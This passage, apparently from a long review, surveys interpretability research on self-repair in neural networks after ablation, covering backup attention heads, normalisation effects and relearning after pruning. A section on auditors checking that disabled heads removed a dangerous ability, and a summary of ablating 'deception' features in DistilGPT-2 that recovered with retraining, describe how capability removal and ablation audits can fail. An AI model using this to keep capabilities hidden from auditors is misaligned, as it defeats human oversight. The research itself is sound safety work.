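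Besides affecting the logit, the ablated layer may have written information that other layers would have used. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layer also replaces that information. If the later layer restores only the logit for the next token, a longer task that depends on the missing information could still fail.

### Erasure relaxes

In Rushing and Nanda's simple example of partial erasure, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes the x, but also stops the later one from subtracting 0.7x, an effect they call anti-erasure. The direct effect of the ablation is −x and the total effect is −0.3x, so self-repair is 0.7x.

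This kind of cancellation is common in models that nobody has ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open-weight models, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. MLP layers did most of the cancelling. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during pretraining, as it was missing early on and appeared by about a fifth of the way through.

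Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's output before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the cosine similarity often became positive, meaning that the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output. This looks like erasure weakening and then changing into replacement. Patrawala and colleagues caution that an unrelated mechanism could be responsible for the last step, because removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

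Their two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

### A few neurons do much of the MLP repair

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so Rushing and Nanda could measure how much each neuron in the final layer contributed to the repair. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons. When they ablated one head in the layer before it, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

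When a head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the most helpful neuron was usually one that lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the logit at the same time, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed this single-neuron anti-erasure.

Those neurons change from prompt to prompt, so ablating a fixed set of them may not stop the repair. On the tokens where this head received the most repair, no neuron was among the ten most helpful more than 16% of the time. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that, besides the handful of large changes, about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift by small amounts that partly cancel out.

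### The normalisation factor shrinks

No attention or MLP layer follows the heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, but the model still divides the residual stream by S, a measure of the stream's size, before computing the logits. This step, called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in a simpler form, keeps the numbers in a stable range. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, because the output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. S then shrinks too, and dividing by a smaller number makes every remaining contribution larger.

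Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect. Let r be the final residual stream, w the weights for the correct token, and Δh the change in the head's output. The original logit is r·w/S. With the new factor S′, the logit after ablation is

(r + Δh)·w/S′ = (S/S′)(r·w/S) + (S/S′)(Δh·w/S)

The first bracket after S/S′ is the original logit, and the second is ΔDE, measured with the original factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

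Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

A 2% change in the normalisation factor offsets more than half of the drop in the logit, although no other head or neuron changes its output. The change scales the whole logit of about 15, so it restores about 0.3 of the 0.5 that the ablated head supplied.

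The same 2% increase also applies to the logits of competing tokens. If the nearest competitor had a logit of 5 and the head did not affect it, it rises to 5.1, and the correct token's lead shrinks from 10 to 9.69. If the competitor's logit was 14 instead, it rises to 14.28, and the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.51. That loss of 0.49 is almost all of the head's original contribution. Normalisation therefore offsets some of the loss when the lead is large but very little when it is small, which is when an ablation is most likely to change the model's answer.

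How S changes depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. Zero ablation sometimes changed S so much that the logit rose when Rushing and Nanda removed a head that had been raising it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed during the experiment.

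Averaged over many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. This figure is rough, since it depends on Rushing and Nanda's choice to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They did this because the percentage can be enormous when the direct effect is tiny.

Whether this counts as self-repair depends on how the direct effect is defined. The formula c·w/S holds S fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, instead recalculated S after subtracting each head's output in GPT-2 Small. The two versions of the direct effect differed by 49% of the effect's average size. With the recalculated version, the head in the worked example has a direct effect of −0.21, the same as its total effect, so there is no self-repair. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2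 models to run with a constant in place of S, which slightly reduced performance. The difference between the two versions then fell to zero because S could no longer change.

### How much each mechanism contributes

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these mechanisms in one account. The task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured the difference between the two names' logits, which avoids the problem of normalisation raising both.

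Some heads, which they call retrieval heads, copy the right name to the end of the sentence and raise its logit. Others, called copy-suppression heads, look for a name that the model is already predicting and lower its logit. They do by attention what the erasing MLP layers do, and ablating the retrieval heads leaves them with less to suppress. The accounting is

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution lost with the retrieval heads and H is the loss that remains in the output. R is the relaxation of copy suppression, B the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Copy suppression relaxed by 0.32 and other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

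They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model so that the direct loss was about 0.8 logits, and tested it on 2,000 new sentences. The table gives the results in logits, with B split into attention heads and MLP layers.

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Copy suppression relaxes | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Loss that remains |
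|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of it. The mechanism also varied, so studying only one of these models could easily have led to the wrong general conclusion. At 410 million parameters, most of the recovery came from reduced copy suppression, whereas at 1 billion it came almost entirely from other attention heads.

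Part of the decline with size resembles a ceiling effect. A head that suppresses the right name can restore at most the amount it was removing. In the intact models, copy suppression removed about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters and only 0.2 at 12 billion, so the largest model had little to restore.

The small net response from other heads in the largest model is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues identified 34 heads in that model whose contribution increased after the ablation, and held their outputs at the original values. This raised the remaining loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all other heads had been only 0.07. Some heads were evidently offsetting the damage to the answer, and others may have been adding to it, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested the second possibility.

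The researchers also tested what triggers the response. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads only, rather than ablating it for the whole network. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed, so losing the signal from their own input was not enough to trigger them. The backup heads seem to depend on wider changes in the computation.

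Later layers can also offset damage that falls short of removal. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

These results are evidence against the assumption that bigger networks must have more spare capacity and therefore repair themselves better. They are too limited to show that self-repair disappears in the largest models, because they cover only one simple task and even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards.

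### Models that are not pure transformers

Some newer models replace some of their attention layers with layers that need less computation and keep a running summary of the input. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed parts of two small language models of this kind. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 6 attention layers and 18 running-summary layers. Removing the six attention layers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 625. Removing six layers at random raised it to an average of 41,154 over five trials.

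Removing attention layers did less damage on average than removing random layers, but the difference reflects the importance of the first layer more than the model's ability to compensate for missing attention layers. One of the five random trials included the first layer and produced a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is better than the result for the attention layers. Borobia and colleagues urge caution because of the high variance, and they measured damage without separating direct from total effects.

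An ablation score can depend as much on where the damage falls as on what the ablated part was doing. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan through the pieces of an image in order. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. They then made a second change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its numbers among the channels so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed.

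In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29. Across all 12 blocks, the average difference between real and shuffled damage was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Losing any one block's information therefore did almost no harm beyond that of disturbing the network at that spot. The same test showed clear differences in DeiT-Small, a pure attention model, where one real ablation was 4.2 points worse than its control. The two models differ partly because single ablations did so little damage in MambaVision.

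Removing blocks together did far more damage than removing them one at a time. When Kousar and Zia ablated the six attention blocks individually, the losses added up to 2.96 points, but ablating all six at once led to a loss of 20.58 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the losses were 1.06 and 3.90 points. Any large disturbance would cause some of this damage, so they also applied shuffled changes to whole groups, using the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that the changes still reinforced one another. The shuffled changes led to a loss of 7.81 points for the attention blocks and 1.80 for the Mamba blocks. The rest of the damage from ablation depended on what the blocks had computed.

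The most natural reading is that the blocks carry overlapping information, so the others can make up for any one that is removed, and the loss appears only when the whole group is removed. But Kousar and Zia did not record how each later block's contribution changed, so they cannot say whether the remaining blocks did more after an ablation or had been supplying the same information all along. For pairs of blocks, shuffled changes reproduced most of the extra damage, with one clear exception among the four pairs they tested this way. The larger loss from removing attention could be due to its position, because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage of the network.

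## Hidden backup components, and whether self-repair is a response to damage

It is unclear whether MambaVision's surviving parts do anything new after an ablation. The same question arises for the best-studied case of self-repair, a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that complete a sentence with a person's name.

### The name-mover circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object. The model has to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. They measured success by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the correct name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name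 had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three late heads, the name-movers, then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two other late heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name-movers.

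Ablating all three name-movers at once reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%. Other late heads were now raising the logit for "Mary", and the eight strongest became known as backup name-movers. Before the ablation, four of these had closely resembled name-movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied "John".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template. Their margin was 2.57 before they removed any heads. The table gives the average loss in logits, both as the sum of the losses from removing each head alone and as the loss from removing the same heads together.

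| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads has little effect while the other remains. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for randomly chosen heads the joint loss is roughly the sum of the separate losses. With all eleven heads removed, half the margin remains and the model still gets about 71% of the sentences right.

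The eight listed backups supplied only about half of the recovery in direct effects. The name-movers had contributed 2.52 logits to the margin. After their removal, the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of all the remaining heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The remaining heads include the two negative name-movers, which had less to oppose once the name-movers were gone.

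### Searching for parts that matter only after a loss

Most methods for ranking components look at the intact model, so they can miss a part that becomes important only when another part is missing. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, compares each part's importance before and after such a loss. The researcher first chooses a primary set S of components, here the three name-movers, and then takes these steps:

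1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate one candidate head u and record the change, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Restore u, ablate all of S together, and record the new logits, z(S).
4. Ablate u as well and record the further change, δ(u|S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Score the candidate by how much its effect has grown: score(u) = E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u)).
6. Do the same for every other head and rank them by score.

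E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary. For a list v of logit changes,

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i. This is the variance of the change, with likely tokens counting for more, and the method averages it over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero, since it leaves the probabilities alone. The researcher doesn't have to say which answer is right. A head that is equally important with and without the name-movers also scores zero, because step 5 subtracts the importance it already had.

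Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to simpler scores. In a version of their example, let q be the signal from the name-movers, equal to 1 when they are present and 0 when they are gone. Head b can supply the same signal, while head n has no connection to the output. Both have an activation of 1, and the output is

y = q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model q = 1, so y = 1 whatever b is. Ablating either b or n changes nothing, and both heads have zero gradient. Any score that uses only a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rate b and n the same. With the name-movers removed, y = b. The output is still 1, but ablating b now reduces it to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

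The proof covers only measurements of one head at a time, and comparing heads can reveal more, even in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how closely their activity correlated with that of the name-movers, they found the backups almost as well as with conditional co-ablation. The real backups were also not fully dormant, since they already contributed 0.57 logits.

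#### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues report accuracy as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, which means it correctly ranked about 1,000 of the 1,064 possible pairs of 8 backups and 133 other candidates. The best standard method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after the removal, without subtracting its earlier effect, gave 0.758. However, only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups.

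Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name-movers, which may have made the test too easy. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and could copy it but contributed little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and ablating heads individually scored 0.444.

They also checked whether any damage of similar size would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in effect on the margin, effect on the whole output and depth in the network. When the method started from these sets instead of the name-movers, it scored about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing. The backups respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular.

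The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families on repeated sequences of random tokens, which models continue by using induction heads to look up what came next the first time. After removing the four strongest induction heads, they removed ten more heads picked by conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but in three of them, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage still. Averaged over model families, removing conditional co-ablation's picks did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.86 times for the method that had scored 0.665 on GPT-2 Small. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage on the name task did not carry over, and there were no documented backups to check its picks against.

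### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is opposition that the network exerts constantly and that an ablation merely releases. In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

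Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation by a measured amount. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then dose λ sets it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement the formula becomes 4 + 2λ. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 moves it to the uninformative midpoint of 4, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value of 2, so the neuron now signals "false". Zero ablation is a dose of −2, well past a complete reversal. Replacing the activation with a dataset average of 4.5 is a dose of 0.25. The same ablation method can therefore give different prompts very different doses, none of which the researcher chose.

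They then measured how much a later part of the network contributed to the right verdict at each dose. To do this they gave that part its value from the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how much the margin fell. Their law for this contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. One neuron in Llama-3-8B has own ≈ −0.011 and γ ≈ −0.032 on true statements. By the law it contributes −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 at the midpoint and +0.021 after a full swap.

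Of 81 later directions (neurons and similar units), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The share of counterweights can't be generalized to a typical network, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The 68 directions also only had to have a nonzero slope, which is a weaker requirement than a straight-line response.

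Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape of the response separately by fitting lines to three doses and predicting the response at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted better, so the response is smooth and nearly linear. It flattened beyond a full reversal, and they claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

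The weights alone partly predicted the strength of the link. Parts whose input weights lined up with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, although the alignment could not predict whether a slope was positive or negative. This is good evidence that the connections behind the response exist before any intervention.

Normalisation could have produced a similar pattern by amplifying everything that remained. In the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked for this, it explained at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda found a much larger share, but the results don't conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposite one, whereas deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that the 4.5% limit holds for deletion.

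### Switched on, or released?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the name-mover circuit, swapping two of the three name-movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of the negative name-movers, had by far the steepest slope. The other negative name-mover had a curved response, which straightened when they controlled head 10.7 as well. They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a link that was already active.

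The backups as a group contribute steadily more as the name-movers weaken. Gong and colleagues turned the name-movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much margin the model lost when they also ablated a backup. The average loss rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, which is almost a straight line. This rules out the possibility that the backups as a group switch on only after serious damage, because their contribution would then have stayed flat before jumping.

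But a straight line doesn't show that the backups had been opposing anything. In the earlier example, y = q + (1 − q)b, if q falls gradually from 1 to 0 with the dose λ, head b contributes 1 − λ. This is the dose law with own = 1 and γ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues' definition therefore counts a head as a counterweight even if it does nothing in the intact model and takes over completely after ablation. Any backup that responds smoothly will have a negative slope, so the slope can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts.

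The level of a part's contribution is more informative. When the signal is removed, the contribution of a part that only opposes it rises from negative to about zero, while a backup's contribution ends up clearly above zero because the backup supplies the answer itself. By this standard, the four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, oppose the signal rather than back it up. The fitted value of "own" is negative for all four, so they still work against the right answer when the core's signal is absent. They help only once that signal is reversed, because opposing the core then means supporting the right answer.

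In GPT-2 Small, the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads was positive before the name-mover heads were ablated and about three times as large afterwards. Removing the backups reduced performance by 0.30 logits with the name-movers in place and by a further 1.02 logits with the name-movers ablated, so the backups must have been supplying the name.

Both kinds of repair occur in this circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured how much each later attention head's contribution changed after they ablated the name-movers. The two negative name-movers accounted for 39% of the total change, almost all of it because they had less to suppress. Other heads, which had shown no large negative effect before the ablation, began to support the right name afterwards. McDougall and colleagues concluded that these backups work by a different mechanism.

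The two 2026 papers thus conflict less than they appear to. Both are consistent with fixed wiring and a gradual response, and they differ mostly over whether a backup was idle or already held back. They do disagree about head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues use to illustrate a dormant backup. They found that its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The experiments are not quite comparable, because Gong and colleagues deleted three name-movers and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped two and measured total effects.

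A decisive test would be to look for a component with no measurable link to the signal in the intact model, weaken the signal in very small steps, and check whether the component stays inactive until the weakening reaches some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such components.

### Why would a network repair itself?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues later showed that self-repair can occur without dropout, though dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

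The conjecture that accidental breaks during training act as a natural form of dropout does not fully explain self-repair. Even in a network with no backup components, normalisation and weaker opposition from other components can offset an ablation.

Copy suppression improves the intact model's predictions, so tolerance of damage need not be the reason it exists. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues attribute about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this behaviour, which also makes the head lower the logit of "Mary" in the name task. They do not know why training produces such heads, but they also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

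Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader idea that could explain the backups that supply the answer. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose an early head writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first capable head copies the name and cancels the signal, so later heads don't copy it again. If someone ablates that head, the signal remains and the next capable head copies the name, without any part of the model having to detect the damage.

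Several observations fit this. The backup name-movers also copy names in ordinary text, even when nothing is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, skipping the layers in between, the backups began copying the name. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when the researchers added its own output to its input, as if that output signaled that the task was already done. Its contribution fell further as they added more.

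Other heads instead contributed more after receiving their own output. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads, and heads that copy information from the previous token, do not undergo self-repair. Some tasks need several heads working in sequence, which later layers cannot easily repeat. The simplest version of the hypothesis also fits badly with the backup heads that Gupta and colleagues studied. It predicts that a missing "done" signal should activate these heads, but they hardly reacted when the signal was removed from their input. Iterative inference may describe some simple copying tasks, but it is not yet a general explanation.

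Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. They became more cautious after finding how much normalisation contributed to the repair, because that contribution is a side effect of arithmetic that exists for other reasons. Ablation also puts a network in an unnatural state, so its behaviour afterwards may reveal little about what training selected for.

### What an ablation test can tell an auditor

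Suppose a developer has disabled some attention heads and wants an auditor to confirm that the model has lost a dangerous ability. A large drop in performance is useful evidence that the model was relying on those heads, provided that an equally large but unrelated disturbance lowers performance much less. This evidence applies only to the prompts and ablation values the auditor tried.

A small drop is much harder to interpret. Removing GPT-2 Small's name-movers reduces the margin by 11%, even though they are its largest direct contributors. The heads might be unimportant, backups might have replaced them, or other heads might have stopped opposing them. The auditor can narrow this down by comparing the total effect with the direct effect, and by repeating the ablation with later heads held at their outputs from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backups fixed, the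 margin fell by another 0.57. This method cannot distinguish a backup from an opposing head, because an opposing head held at its old output keeps pushing against the answer, which also lowers the margin. To tell them apart, the auditor has to check whether the head's own contribution is positive after the ablation.

Testing components one at a time will not find every backup. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Conditional co-ablation avoids testing most of these combinations if the auditor already knows some of the important heads. In Gong and colleagues' tests, starting with one correct name-mover gave a score of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name-movers reduced the score to 0.74, so a poor first guess can mislead the search.

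Searching for the set of heads whose removal does the most damage can also mislead. One standard method chose eight heads. Removing them along with the name-movers reduced accuracy on the name task to 18%, but none of the eight was a documented backup. Their removal also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the documented backups did.

Even a closely studied circuit may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their 26-head circuit and the full model differently. Randomly chosen sets produced only small differences, but a targeted search found sets that left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out. An auditor who sees a disabled circuit fail therefore still has to test whether the whole model can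 do the task.

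## How functions move to other parts when a network is trained after ablation

A model that fails after an ablation may recover with further training. Training can build a new version of the lost function in another part of the network, which self-repair within a forward pass cannot do.

### Why training rebuilds a function

Consider a tiny network in which two parts receive the same input x. The output is ax + bx, the correct output is x, and training has settled on a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. If a researcher ablates the first part, the output drops to 0.2x. When the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent then changes b at each step by

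Δb = η(x − output)x

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 and x = 1, b rises from 0.2 to 0.28, then to 0.352, and after 20 steps it has reached 0.90. The surviving part now does nearly all the work.

The update multiplies an error by a signal x, like the adaptation rule for a stuck actuator. It is zero when the output is already correct or x is zero, so training rebuilds a function only if its absence causes errors on the new data and some part that can still change receives the signal. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) removed an entire processing pathway from a small recurrent network. Retraining only the output layer brought partial recovery on a memory task and almost none on a parity task. The output layer could only recombine what the rest of the network still computed.

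The result also depends on whether the ablation stays in place. If the researcher holds a at zero, b grows towards 1. If the researcher sets a to zero only once, training raises both weights by equal amounts, a to 0.4 and b to 0.6. The first part therefore partly recovers, while the second does more than before the ablation.

### Relearning after neuron pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then tried to remove the concept of location names. They ranked the neurons by how much their average activation on location words differed from their average on other words. They pruned the top half by setting those neurons' weights to zero, then trained the models on the same task again.

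The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed names and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

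DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs. But pruning half of all the neurons removes far more than one concept, and the scores cover every kind of name, not just locations. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the location neurons, which is odd if the ranking had found the neurons that mattered most. That model also finished above its starting score, so some of the improvement probably came from extra training rather than recovery.

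Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to locations fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. The pattern is less clear in the other models. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly, and the last layer's share rose from 1% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, the paper gives two starting figures for the last layer, 26% and 7%. A layer's share can also rise because pruning removed more neurons from other layers. The results are better evidence that the concept can move than that it moves in a particular direction.

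One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back in the top five, beside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons like this were "primed" because they already represented something similar, though they caution that the relationship was loose. The update rule gives a reason to expect priming, because a neuron already active on place-like words receives a larger update than a silent one.

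Sometimes a function returns to its original part instead of moving. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a language model had lost an attention head that helped it complete the second of two years so that it was later than the first. Three epochs of retraining on the original data brought the same head back, with much the same attention pattern as before.

### Competition between tasks in a vision network

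Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, compared one-time and permanent ablation directly. Their network could recognise 1,714 people by their faces and 423 categories of object. In its last convolutional layer, which detects patterns across the image, they identified the 20% of units whose ablation most damaged performance on each task. Ablating the face units lowered face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%.

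Retraining on faces brought accuracy back to at least its original level, whether Miao and Dobs ablated the face units once at the start or kept them off throughout. The network recovered even when both the face and object units were permanently off. Performance fell only on a task that the retraining did not include.

After the one-time ablations and retraining, Miao and Dobs removed the same units again to test whether those units had regained their original function. Removing the object units impaired object recognition about as much as it had the first time. The face units regained more of their importance when the network was retrained on both tasks than when it was retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that a harder task, or competition between tasks, makes reusing the old units the quickest way to lower the loss.

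With the face units permanently off, the object units still mattered about as much for object recognition as before. Miao and Dobs infer that the network had not repurposed them for face recognition, although a unit could in principle serve both tasks. They did not identify the units that replaced the face units, which could have been in the remaining 80% of that layer or in any other layer.

### Cyclic ablation

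Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, removed and retrained the same behaviour ten times in DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. The behaviour was "deception", which here meant giving a false answer to a prompt that asked for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each feature received the score

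score = (maximum activation on false statements) / (average activation on true statements)

with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. In each cycle, Kapelko ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, then trained the model for five epochs on false statements only. The deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered during training, with no lasting decline over the ten cycles. Meanwhile, perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

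This is weak evidence about deception, because producing a false sentence on request doesn't involve misleading anyone. The score also compares a maximum with an average, so a feature that behaves identically on true and false statements would score 8 if it averaged 1 and peaked at 8. Kapelko ran no control with random features and acknowledges that one would have helped. Recovery was also expected, because the retraining directly rewarded false statements. Most of the rise in perplexity came during retraining, and repeated training on 1,000 statements might have caused it without any ablation. A model this small may also have much less redundancy than a large one.

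Kapelko first tried blocking the same features in every cycle, but this failed, and perplexity reached 120 after the first round of retraining. Kapelko concluded that the training had changed the model's activations so much that the old dictionary no longer described them. A block based on measurements taken before retraining can therefore miss its target.

### Blocking a concept during every update

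Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The researcher finds directions in the residual stream that represent an unwanted concept, ablates them throughout fine-tuning, and lifts the ablation afterwards. If v is such a direction, with length 1, the ablation replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

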